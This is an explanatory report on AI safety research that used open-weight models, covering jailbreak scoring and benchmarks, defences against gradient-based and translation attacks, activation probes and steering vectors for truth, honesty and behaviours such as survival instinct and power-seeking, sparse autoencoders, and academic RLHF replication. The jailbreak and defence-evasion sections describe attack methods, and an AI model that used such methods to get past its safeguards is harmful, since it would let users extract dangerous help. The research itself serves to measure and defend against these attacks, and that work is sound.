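Meade and colleagues' suggestion that preference training makes the difference is less certain, because Meta also gave Llama 2-Chat far more safety training than the copy received. The main tests also used only 25 requests, so a single response could change a result by 4 percentage points. The experiment still needed gradients, a base model and a chat version with serious safety training, and no open release before Llama 2 offered all three.

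### What counts as a successful attack?

Zou and colleagues defined success as a reasonable attempt to do what the request asked, but their automatic scoring was cruder. A program looked for phrases typical of refusals and counted any response without one as a success. A response that was rambling, off topic or based on a misreading of the question therefore counted as compliance.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) paid five people to rate 1,361 responses from 0 (no use to an attacker) to 1 (fully harmful), and compared their ratings with those of automatic methods. One method, which searches responses for refusal phrases, overstated the attacks' success by 0.484 on average. It also tended to rank the least useful attacks near the top.

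Their own method has a language model judge whether a response refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two run from 0 to 1. A response that does not refuse but offers nothing specific and is barely convincing, at 0.25, scores 0.125. Phrase matching would give it the full 1. This method overstated success by only 0.012 on average. Its scores typically differed from the human ratings by 0.077 in one direction or the other, compared with 0.580 for phrase matching.

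Souly and colleagues found that prompts which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the attacker often gets a poor answer. This explains part of the gap.

The problem persists. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and the newer Qwen3, using 50 requests and three scoring methods. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models.

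| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Language model using StrongREJECT's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Gradient-based search | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Rewording, using text only | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best attack by two of these measures and the worst by the third. When the researchers read Vicuna's final responses to the translation attack, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. That discredits the 96%, but the last column could also be wrong, because nobody had checked these scores against human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several scoring methods on labelled data. StrongREJECT did consistently well, although all the methods had more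 trouble with ambiguous answers than with plain refusals.

### A shared test

Attack papers also used different requests, models and response lengths, which made their success rates nearly impossible to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that response length alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. Its benchmark standardises such details and contains 510 harmful behaviours. The first round of tests covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, 24 of them open.

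Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones in the same family, but safety varied a lot between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

HarmBench also addresses the objection that a model's answers add nothing to what a search engine provides. One researcher searched the web for ten minutes for each of 20 requests from Zou and colleagues' earlier test set, and found answers to half. The same method found no answers to 20 HarmBench requests that come with specific background information.

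Open weights provided a way to measure attacks, as well as many of the models tested. Mazeika and colleagues did not want to rely on a closed model that its owner might change or withdraw within a year, so they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Its judgements matched people's 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for an earlier method that used GPT-4 and 69.9% for searching responses for refusal phrases.

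Souly and colleagues needed an open model for a different reason. Few of their 17 attacks worked on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2-Chat, so they had too few harmful answers to test the scoring. They added Dolphin, a version of Mistral AI's later Mixtral model that others had trained not to refuse requests.

### Defences around the model

Two months after the attack paper, a group at the University of Maryland tested some simple defences. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, started from the fact that the prompts found by gradient search look like gibberish. A language model can detect gibberish by its log-perplexity,

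−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where n is the number of tokens. If a typical token has a probability of 1 in 20, the result is about 3. At 1 in 5,000 it is about 8.5. The filter rejects any prompt above a threshold.

Another defence has ChatGPT paraphrase each request before the chat model sees it, which usually removes the gibberish. A third splits words into smaller tokens than usual, such as "study" and "ing" for "studying", to disrupt any string that depends on an exact sequence of tokens. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

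| Defence | Attack success | Cost to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | Blocked 11% of harmless requests |
| Paraphrasing | 5% | Answer quality fell by roughly 10% |
| Splitting tokens | 52% | Wins against a reference model fell from 54% to 48% |

Paraphrasing brought the share of harmful requests that Vicuna complied with back to what it was without an attack. It helped Alpaca much less, because Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. With paraphrasing the rate was slightly lower, at 88%, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request. Splitting tokens raised Vicuna's rate of harmful responses from 6% to 11% when there was no attack. The filter was very effective but too imprecise to use alone, and Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

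A defence may fail once attackers know about it, so the group attacked its own defences. Attacks adapted to a stricter version of the filter got past it at most about a third of the time, and they worked less well as the researchers forced the prompts to look more natural. But the researchers defeated paraphrasing when they had the weights of the paraphrasing model, Llama 2-Chat. An outsider would find this much harder with ChatGPT, whose weights are not public.

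The researchers needed open chat models to create the attacks and to test how well attacks adapted to the defences would work. The filter did not need a 2023 model, since GPT-2 can also compute perplexity. A company can put any of these defences in front of a closed model, and, like the protected fine-tuning described earlier, they mainly benefit closed models. People who run a model on their own machine can leave the filter out, and Jain and colleagues point out that they could also fine-tune the refusals away.

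### Defences inside the model

Adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, attacks a model during training and teaches it the right response. Creating an attack takes a few gradient computations for images but thousands of model runs for text, because tokens can't be changed by small amounts and the attacker has to search for ones that work. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on harmful prompts that people had written, but this only reduced the success rate of the gradient-based attack on Alpaca from 96% to 95%.

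Mazeika and colleagues found a cheaper way to train on the real thing. One attack prompt took 20 minutes to create on a data-centre GPU, so they kept a pool of prompts and updated some of them at each step instead of starting afresh. Training minimised the sum of

−log(1 − p) and −log q,

plus the usual loss on ordinary conversations. Here p is the probability that the model begins a harmful answer and q is the probability that it refuses. At p = 0.5 the first term is 0.69, and at p = 0.01 it is only 0.01.

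They trained the Mistral 7B base model this way, which took 16 hours on eight GPUs. The gradient-based attack then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. The trained model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, while Mistral AI's own chat version scored 6.5.

The method made the model very resistant to attacks like those used in training, but only somewhat more resistant to others. Averaged over all attacks, Llama 2-Chat was still more robust. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) nevertheless describes this pairing of attacks and defences as one of HarmBench's main strengths.

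Two defences from 2024 avoid searching for prompts. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead of its input, and teaches the model to behave well despite the change. Activations can change by small amounts, so gradients quickly find a damaging change. Circuit breaking scrambles the activations on harmful text but leaves them much the same on harmless text. Both aim to block harmful answers whatever the prompt.

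Later tests of circuit breaking had mixed results. *Deep Ignorance* found that it held up when the prompt contained dangerous information but not after fine-tuning on harmless data. That weakness matters less for a company that keeps its weights private.

An outsider cannot build any of these defences through an API. The starting model did not need to refuse harmful requests already, since Mazeika and colleagues took a base model and trained it to refuse. They could have used GPT-J, but making such a weak model robust would have shown little about useful assistants. Mistral 7B was good enough that any quality lost to the defence was worth measuring, and small enough to train on one server.

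### What needed only text

Much jailbreak research needs no gradients. People found the first jailbreaks of ChatGPT by hand, and later methods have one language model rewrite requests until another complies. Nguyen and colleagues found that a text-only attack did about twice as well as the gradient-based search when a language model judged the answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the text-only attack had five attempts at each request and the gradient-based search had one. But Mazeika and colleagues chose the gradient-based attack for training because they had found it the most effective against robust models such as Llama 2-Chat.

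The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2-Chat 50 harmful requests in their original wording, 100 times each. By StrongREJECT's criteria, none of the requests succeeded when asked once, but half produced at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. An average chance of 0.7% per attempt would be enough to produce this result. The true rate may be lower still, because the judge could have wrongly marked some harmless answers as harmful, and more attempts make at least one such error more likely.

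An API would also have been enough for this experiment, though the provider might have blocked an account that sent 5,000 harmful requests. With a downloaded model, another group can send the same requests to the same weights and check the answers.

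## What did studies of activations find?

In 2023, outsiders needed a model's weights to study its activations. Researchers used LLaMA, Llama 2 and Pythia to test whether they could detect false statements or dishonest answers from activations, and whether changing the activations would change what the model wrote. Both detection and control often worked on simple tests. But the direction in activation space that best detected a property was often poor at controlling it, and some results were weaker with new data, other behaviours or larger models.

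### Probes and steering vectors

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers for each token instead of several thousand. A researcher runs the model on many true and false statements and records the activations at the end of each. The activations average (2, 1) for the true statements and (0, 1) for the false ones. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so truth affects the first number but not the second.

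Researchers can use that difference as a probe. To classify a new activation, such as (0.5, 3), they subtract the midpoint between the two averages, (1, 1), which leaves (−0.5, 2). They then multiply this by the difference, (2, 0), number by number, and add the results to get −1. The function σ from Llama 2's reward model turns −1 into 0.27, so the estimated probability that the statement is true is 27%. Many researchers instead find the direction by logistic regression, which adjusts it until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as well as possible.

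The same difference can be used as a steering vector. Adding half of it, (1, 0), to the activation while the model runs changes the activation from (0.5, 3) to (1.5, 3), and the probe now gives the statement a 73% chance of being true. The later layers use the changed activation. If the model then treats the statement as true, the direction probably affects its computation, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show.

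### True and false statements

Early truth probes did badly on new kinds of statement. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" may detect only that the two names often occur together, and will then get "Paris is not in France" wrong. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) cites a critique that found one group's probes failed in this way on statements with "not", and says that the unsupervised probes of Burns and colleagues had similar problems.

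"The Geometry of Truth" (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) tested whether better probes were possible. It ran new sets of simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions, through the Llama 2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. To find which activations to probe, it gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a sentence about Toronto. Replacing activations at the end of the sentence, including those at the full stop, made the model more likely to label the statement true.

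The activations represented different things depending on the model's size. In the smallest model, activations for statements comparing two numbers clustered by wording, such as whether the statement contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true comparisons from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The largest model used the same direction for both. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false.

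These probes might still have detected likely text instead of true text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These other probes did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tend to be unlikely text. For example, the model's most probable continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. So the models represent something related to truth beyond how likely the text is.

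The next experiment tested whether steering with the directions could change the model's verdict on a statement about a Spanish word. The score is 0 if steering had no effect and 1 if it made the model call false statements true as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. If steering raises the average for false statements to 0.4, it has covered 1.2 of the 1.6 between them and scores 0.75.

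| Training data and method | 13 billion, false to true | 13 billion, true to false | 70 billion, false to true | 70 billion, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities, Burns and colleagues' method | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities, difference between averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference between averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

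The three methods classified these statements about equally well, but the difference between averages usually steered the model best. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from any other property that overlaps with truth in the activations. The tilt would make the probe more accurate but move its direction away from the one the model uses.

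The probes in the last row were poor at detecting truth, yet their direction steered fairly well, which the theory does not easily explain. This may be partly because true statements about Spanish words are also highly probable text, but Marks and Tegmark say that they cannot fully account for the result. They also acknowledge that their statements were all uncontroversial, so the direction could represent "commonly believed" instead of "true". That difference matters a great deal for alignment, because researchers hope to detect falsehoods that people have not noticed.

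*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer model to offer a possible explanation for why a program that predicts text would represent truth. In the model's training text, true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and then, much later, learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this helped it predict what came next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found a similar pattern in full-sized models. This helps explain why a model might have a truth direction, but it also suggests that the direction may partly track how reliable the surrounding text is.

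### Steering LLaMA towards true answers

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Harvard, had already tried to use such directions to make a model more truthful. The group paired the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to make 5,918 pairs. They then trained a separate probe on each attention head of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Many probes did no better than chance. The best was right 83.3% of the time, whereas always answering "false" would score about 56%.

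They then chose the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and changed each one's output x to

x + αsθ,

where θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, scaled to length 1, s is how much the activations usually vary along it (their standard deviation), and α sets the strength. If s is 0.2, a strength of 15, which the group chose after some trials, moves the output by 3. The model repeats the shift for every token it writes. Because the added vector is always the same, a researcher can build it into the weights, and the model then runs as fast as before.

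TruthfulQA's main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, since a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment". Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 rated each answer for truth and informativeness.

| Model and method | True | True × informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned on true answers | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| LLaMA, steered | 49.1% | 43.5% |
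| LLaMA, with example answers in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| LLaMA, steered and with examples | 53.5% | 51.4% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 74.0% |

For LLaMA, the group used only 5% of the questions to find the directions, so that steering and prompting had the same examples. Prompting scored higher in this comparison, and it doesn't require access to the model's weights. Adding steering to prompting raised the score by only two points. The gains on Alpaca and Vicuna look far larger, but the group found those directions using half the questions at a time, and the table has no prompted versions of those models for comparison. Steering also made Vicuna less informative, as dividing its two scores shows that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%.

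The choice of direction mattered here too. In a separate comparison on LLaMA, steering along the difference between averages raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probe's direction and 33.4% for Burns and colleagues' method.

The same vectors also raised accuracy a little on other tests, so they did not merely fit quirks of TruthfulQA. It rose from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

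Li and colleagues also report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy and the accuracy of LLaMA's answers, and take it as a sign that the model has information that its answers don't reflect. The improvement from steering supports this, but the size of the gap is misleading because a probe only has to classify one answer as true or false, which is easier than producing a true answer or picking one out from several false ones.

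### Honesty, morality and power

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied similar methods to many more properties, mostly in Llama 2-Chat and versions of Vicuna. To find a direction for truthfulness, they put each answer into a template with a question about its truthfulness and recorded the activations at the last token. They then took differences between pairs of activations and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This method needs 5 to 128 examples, and it needs labels only to choose a layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

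The table compares the method with two ways of using the model's output on TruthfulQA's hardest multiple-choice questions. The usual test picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The alternative prompts the model to describe how truthful each answer is.

| Llama 2-Chat | Most probable answer | Asking the model | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
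| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

The ranges cover examples from three sources, one of which was the model itself. Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and that the low scores in the first column are largely due to dishonesty. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. A model that assigns a high probability to a popular misconception may only be predicting what people write, and the larger models gave much better answers when the researchers asked them directly. For the 13-billion-parameter model, asking worked about as well as reading the activations, so access to the weights added little in that case.

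The group also looked for honesty, meaning that a model asserts what it represents as true. They told the model to be honest or dishonest, and found a direction that distinguished the two cases more than 90% of the time on new examples. They then used it as a lie detector on longer answers. In one answer, a student in a made-up story lies about a grade, and the detector reacted to the lie. But it also reacted when the model only discussed what lying would lead to. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, which the researchers take as a sign that it may not track intent. These results come from a handful of examples, so they don't establish how often the detectors make mistakes.

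Adding a fixed honesty vector raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the same TruthfulQA questions from 35.9% to 42.4%. Two variants did better. One runs the model with both an honest and a dishonest instruction and adds the difference in activations. It reached 54.0%, but takes more than three times as much computing for every answer. The other uses LoRA to train the model to produce such activations by itself, and reached 47.5%. (Circuit breaking later trained models on their activations in a similar way.)

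The group also used the LoRA variant to try to reduce power-seeking and immoral choices in text-based games. Over 30 games, the 7-billion-parameter model earned almost the same reward as before, with modest reductions in its power score, from 106.2 to 100.0 (about 6 percent), and its immorality score, from 100.2 to 93.5 (about 7 percent).

One experiment reached the same conclusion about directions for a different property, how good a situation is for the people in it. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but adding or removing its direction hardly changed what the model wrote. The direction given by the difference between averages did well on all the tests.

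### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering is only worth using if it does something that a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning cannot. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) compared it with both. Half of the six researchers worked at Anthropic, which has its own models, but the team used Llama 2-Chat.

An earlier method took the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. According to Panickssery and colleagues, it did not work consistently and its developers had tested it only on GPT-2. The new method averages the difference over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one gives the answer letter that shows a behaviour and the other gives the letter that shows its opposite. The prompts are otherwise identical, so most unrelated differences cancel out.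 The researchers add the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt.

They tried seven behaviours. Corrigibility means accepting changes by the developers, and myopia means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The table gives the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Neither | System prompt | Steering vector | Both |
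|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Myopia | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Steering outperformed the system prompt on four behaviours and did worse on three, and using both gave the highest figure for five. This is good evidence that steering can add to the effect of a prompt. The exception is sycophancy, which fell slightly when the vector was added and also when it was subtracted, in the latter case to 0.56. The researchers note that they could not search all possible prompts, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

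They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on the same multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4 rate how strongly its free-form answers showed each behaviour. Fine-tuning alone had a larger effect than steering on five of the seven behaviours, all except myopia and sycophancy. For survival instinct, the rating rose from 4.75 to 8.86 with fine-tuning and to 5.66 with steering. A model fine-tuned to choose the letters of sycophantic answers showed no sycophancy when it wrote freely, while the steered model became slightly more sycophantic. Steering barely affected refusals in free-form answers. The group did not search for the best fine-tuning settings, so the comparison probably favours steering.

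Panickssery and colleagues say that steering does little harm to a model's other abilities. On a version of MMLU with two options, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Most of the changes were small, but guessing would give 0.5, so the drop to 0.57 removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Larger vectors also made the generated text worse.

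The most useful result for the study of safety training was that vectors taken from the base Llama 2 model also steered the chat model, especially in layers 10 to 15. Meta's training therefore seems to have preserved much of how the model represents these behaviours.

### When steering fails

In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the effect of steering vectors in Llama 2-Chat and a Qwen model varied widely from input to input. For some behaviours, a vector that worked on average pushed many answers the wrong way. Reasonable changes to the prompt could also stop a vector from working. A developer relying on steering as a safeguard would need to know in advance which inputs it fails on.

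Size may be another limit. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated the refusal experiment on all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and found that steering had less effect on larger models. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x),

where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the largest effect at any layer. It gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. If steering kept weakening as models grew, it would be of little use for the most capable ones.

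The evidence is thin, however. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so the good fit is no evidence of how a fourth model would behave. On the fitted curve, nearly all the decline happens between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The study covered only refusal, and Ali and colleagues added the vector at one layer at a time. They suggest trying stronger vectors or several layers at once on larger models, so the large model may only have needed a stronger intervention.

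They also found that steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it at every model size. They attribute this to Meta's training, which had already brought the chat models close to the maximum rate of refusal and so left more room to reduce refusals than to increase them.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors find only the properties that a researcher thinks to look for, while a sparse autoencoder searches for whatever properties the activations contain. A model appears to represent more properties, or features, than a layer has numbers. If so, the features have to share numbers, and a single number may be high for several unrelated reasons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features.

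Suppose again that an activation has two numbers, and that the model uses three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) could be 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder toward the one with less total activity, here 5 instead of 7, on the assumption that only a few features are active at any moment.

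Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, built one in two steps. Given an activation x, it computes how active each feature is,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then adds up the directions, each multiplied by its activity, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

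‖x − x̂‖² + α × (sum of the numbers in c).

The first part penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity. With α at 0.1, the two descriptions of (3, 4) would receive penalties of 0.7 and 0.5. No one specifies what the features should mean.

The group trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. One run took less than an hour on a single GPU. To test whether people could understand the features, the group showed GPT-4 text on which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, while one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The study therefore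 relied on OpenAI's API as well as on open weights. The group chose GPT-3.5 for the predictions because the API returned its token probabilities but not GPT-4's.

In the early layers, the features scored far higher than random directions or those found by older statistical methods. By layer 4, the best of the older methods matched them, and in the last layer the features had almost no advantage. This may be because later features are harder to describe by the text that activates them.

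Some features had sensible effects. Removing one that was active on apostrophes mainly lowered the probability of a following "s", as in "let's". The group also studied the task of completing a sentence with the right name, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2. They could redirect the model's answer by changing fewer features than the standard alternative required.

The reconstruction lost a lot of information, though. Replacing one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's version raised perplexity from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 40. This is a problem for anyone hoping to certify a model as safe by listing all its features, because the list could leave out something that matters for safety.

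*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) argues that the scoring method also fails to distinguish a trained model from one with random weights. If so, a feature can score well because the text contains simple patterns, such as words beginning with "w", even if the model has learned nothing. Cunningham and colleagues compared different methods on the same trained model, so their ranking of the methods may still hold, but the scores are weak evidence about how the model works.

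### Gemma Scope and the doubts of 2025

An autoencoder for one layer of a tiny model could be trained in an hour on one GPU, but a university could not afford to train them for a model worth studying as an assistant. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. This took more than a fifth of the computing used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 22 million gigabytes of activations. The main release contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total.

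Researchers can download all of Gemma Scope under a permissive licence. It gave universities sparse autoencoders they could not have afforded to train, as Pythia and LLaMA had given them language models. It also made them more likely to study Gemma 2, because the autoencoders fit only that model family. Most were trained on the base models, but some were trained on the chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained large autoencoders on their own closed models, which outsiders could read about but not build on.

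Gemma Scope 2 followed in 2025. It covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Like the first release, it includes both autoencoders and transcoders, a related tool, to help researchers trace how a model's internal representations are connected to its behaviour.

By then it was less clear what the features were useful for. Lieberum and colleagues had already warned that researchers did not agree on how to measure an autoencoder's quality. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets. The features gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions where they might be expected to help, such as when examples were few or labels were wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary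 probes were better at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

These results are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors. If a researcher already has labelled examples of the thing to detect, a probe is simpler, takes less compute and is at least as accurate. The results are weaker evidence against using sparse autoencoders for exploration, because a probe can't find a property that nobody thought to label.

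### Would GPT-2 have been enough?

GPT-2 would have been enough for the research on sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues used neither Pythia's checkpoints nor its range of sizes, and their smaller model had fewer parameters than the smallest GPT-2. Pythia's public training data was convenient but not essential. Researchers continued to use GPT-2 for this work after stronger models were available, and the autoencoders OpenAI published in 2024 were for GPT-2 small.

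The basic method of steering did not need a 2023 model either, since its developers first showed it on GPT-2. Li and colleagues point out that their own method would work on any model of this type whose activations a researcher can access. They needed LLaMA for its quality, because steering can only bring out a right answer that the model already contains, and GPT-J's answers to two-option questions had been close to guesswork. GPT-NeoX-20B was also available, but it would have needed nearly three times as much memory as the smallest LLaMA and was no better on MMLU.

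It is harder to tell whether Marks and Tegmark needed a 2023 model. GPT-2 would almost certainly have been too weak, because even the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 sorted some statements by their wording rather than their truth. But the larger OPT models were available for download in 2022, and the 66-billion-parameter version takes slightly less memory than the largest Llama 2. The results don't show whether a truth direction would have appeared in OPT as well.

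Representation engineering and contrastive activation addition depended more clearly on the 2023 releases. To find a direction for honesty, Zou and colleagues needed a model that would follow instructions to be honest or dishonest, which GPT-2 could not do reliably. Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether steering still works after RLHF and how much the training had changed the model's representations. They needed the weights of both a serious RLHF assistant and its base model, in sizes that fit on a university's GPUs, and Llama 2 was the first release to provide these.

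## Could universities reproduce RLHF?

Meta released Llama 2-Chat but not the human comparisons or reward models behind it, so researchers who wanted to know what RLHF does to a model had to run it themselves. By mid-2023, university groups could do this with models of about 7 billion parameters. They had far less human feedback than Meta, and most relied on OpenAI's models to write examples or judge answers. Their most useful findings are about how the training goes wrong.

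### What a replication needs

Reproducing RLHF requires a base model, example answers for supervised fine-tuning, choices between pairs of responses, a reward model and a training algorithm, usually PPO. It also requires a way to tell whether the answers have improved. LLaMA provided a good base model in February 2023, and free software such as RL4LMs and trlX already existed.

PPO takes a lot of memory because it uses four models. It trains the language model and a value model, which predicts, partway through a response, what score the response will get. It also keeps a reward model and a copy of the original language model, both fixed. If each model has 7 billion weights, the two in training take 112 GB apiece and the two fixed ones 14 GB apiece, for a total of 252 GB before activations. A server with eight 80 GB cards can hold that.

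Human feedback was expensive but not out of reach. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. At that rate, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $425,000. Evaluating each new model cost another $242, and a group developing a method may train dozens of models.

Practical knowledge was scarce too. Zheng, Dou and colleagues wrote in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) that the cost of trial and error made researchers reluctant to attempt RLHF at all. So once LLaMA was available, a well-equipped university lacked human feedback and a reliable training method more than it lacked hardware.

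### Volunteers as annotators

OpenAssistant got its feedback from more than 13,500 volunteers, who wrote prompts, replied as the assistant and ranked one another's replies. They produced 10,968 complete conversation trees, each starting from one prompt and branching wherever several people replied. Leaderboards rewarded good contributions, and a "Trollboard" showed moderators which users had drawn the most complaints.

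The project used this data to fine-tune Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon models, but RLHF helped less than expected. On the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, it raised a rating of chat quality from 979 with supervised fine-tuning alone to 1,068. The score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15, and two other scores hardly changed.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* suggests that the reward model may be partly responsible. The volunteers had ranked replies written by people, so the reward model learned little about the mistakes that language models make. Meta's annotators, by contrast, had compared responses from Meta's own models. The explanation is plausible, but the project had yet to test it by collecting rankings of its own models' responses.

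The volunteers were also an unusual group. 89.1% of the annotators identified as male, and their median age was 26. A few very active people contributed much of the data. A reward model trained on the volunteers' rankings learns their preferences, which may differ from those of other users.

### Simulated annotators

Dubois and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tried to make RLHF research cheaper by using OpenAI's models in place of human annotators. They created 13 simulated annotators by giving several models different prompts, then reversed a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand comparisons cost $6, versus $300 with crowdworkers. Before the random reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

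The group wanted to compare training methods using simulated feedback and pay for human feedback only once a method looked promising. To test this approach, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples and trained the resulting model further with both simulated and human feedback. The table shows how often crowdworkers preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Any further training of the models in the table used human feedback.

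| Model | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| LLaMA, base model | 6.5% |
| LLaMA after supervised fine-tuning | 44.3% |
| The same, choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| The same, after PPO | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, asked for short answers | 52.9% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and PPO added 11 points. The simulation ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Most methods took under two hours to train on one server with eight GPUs.

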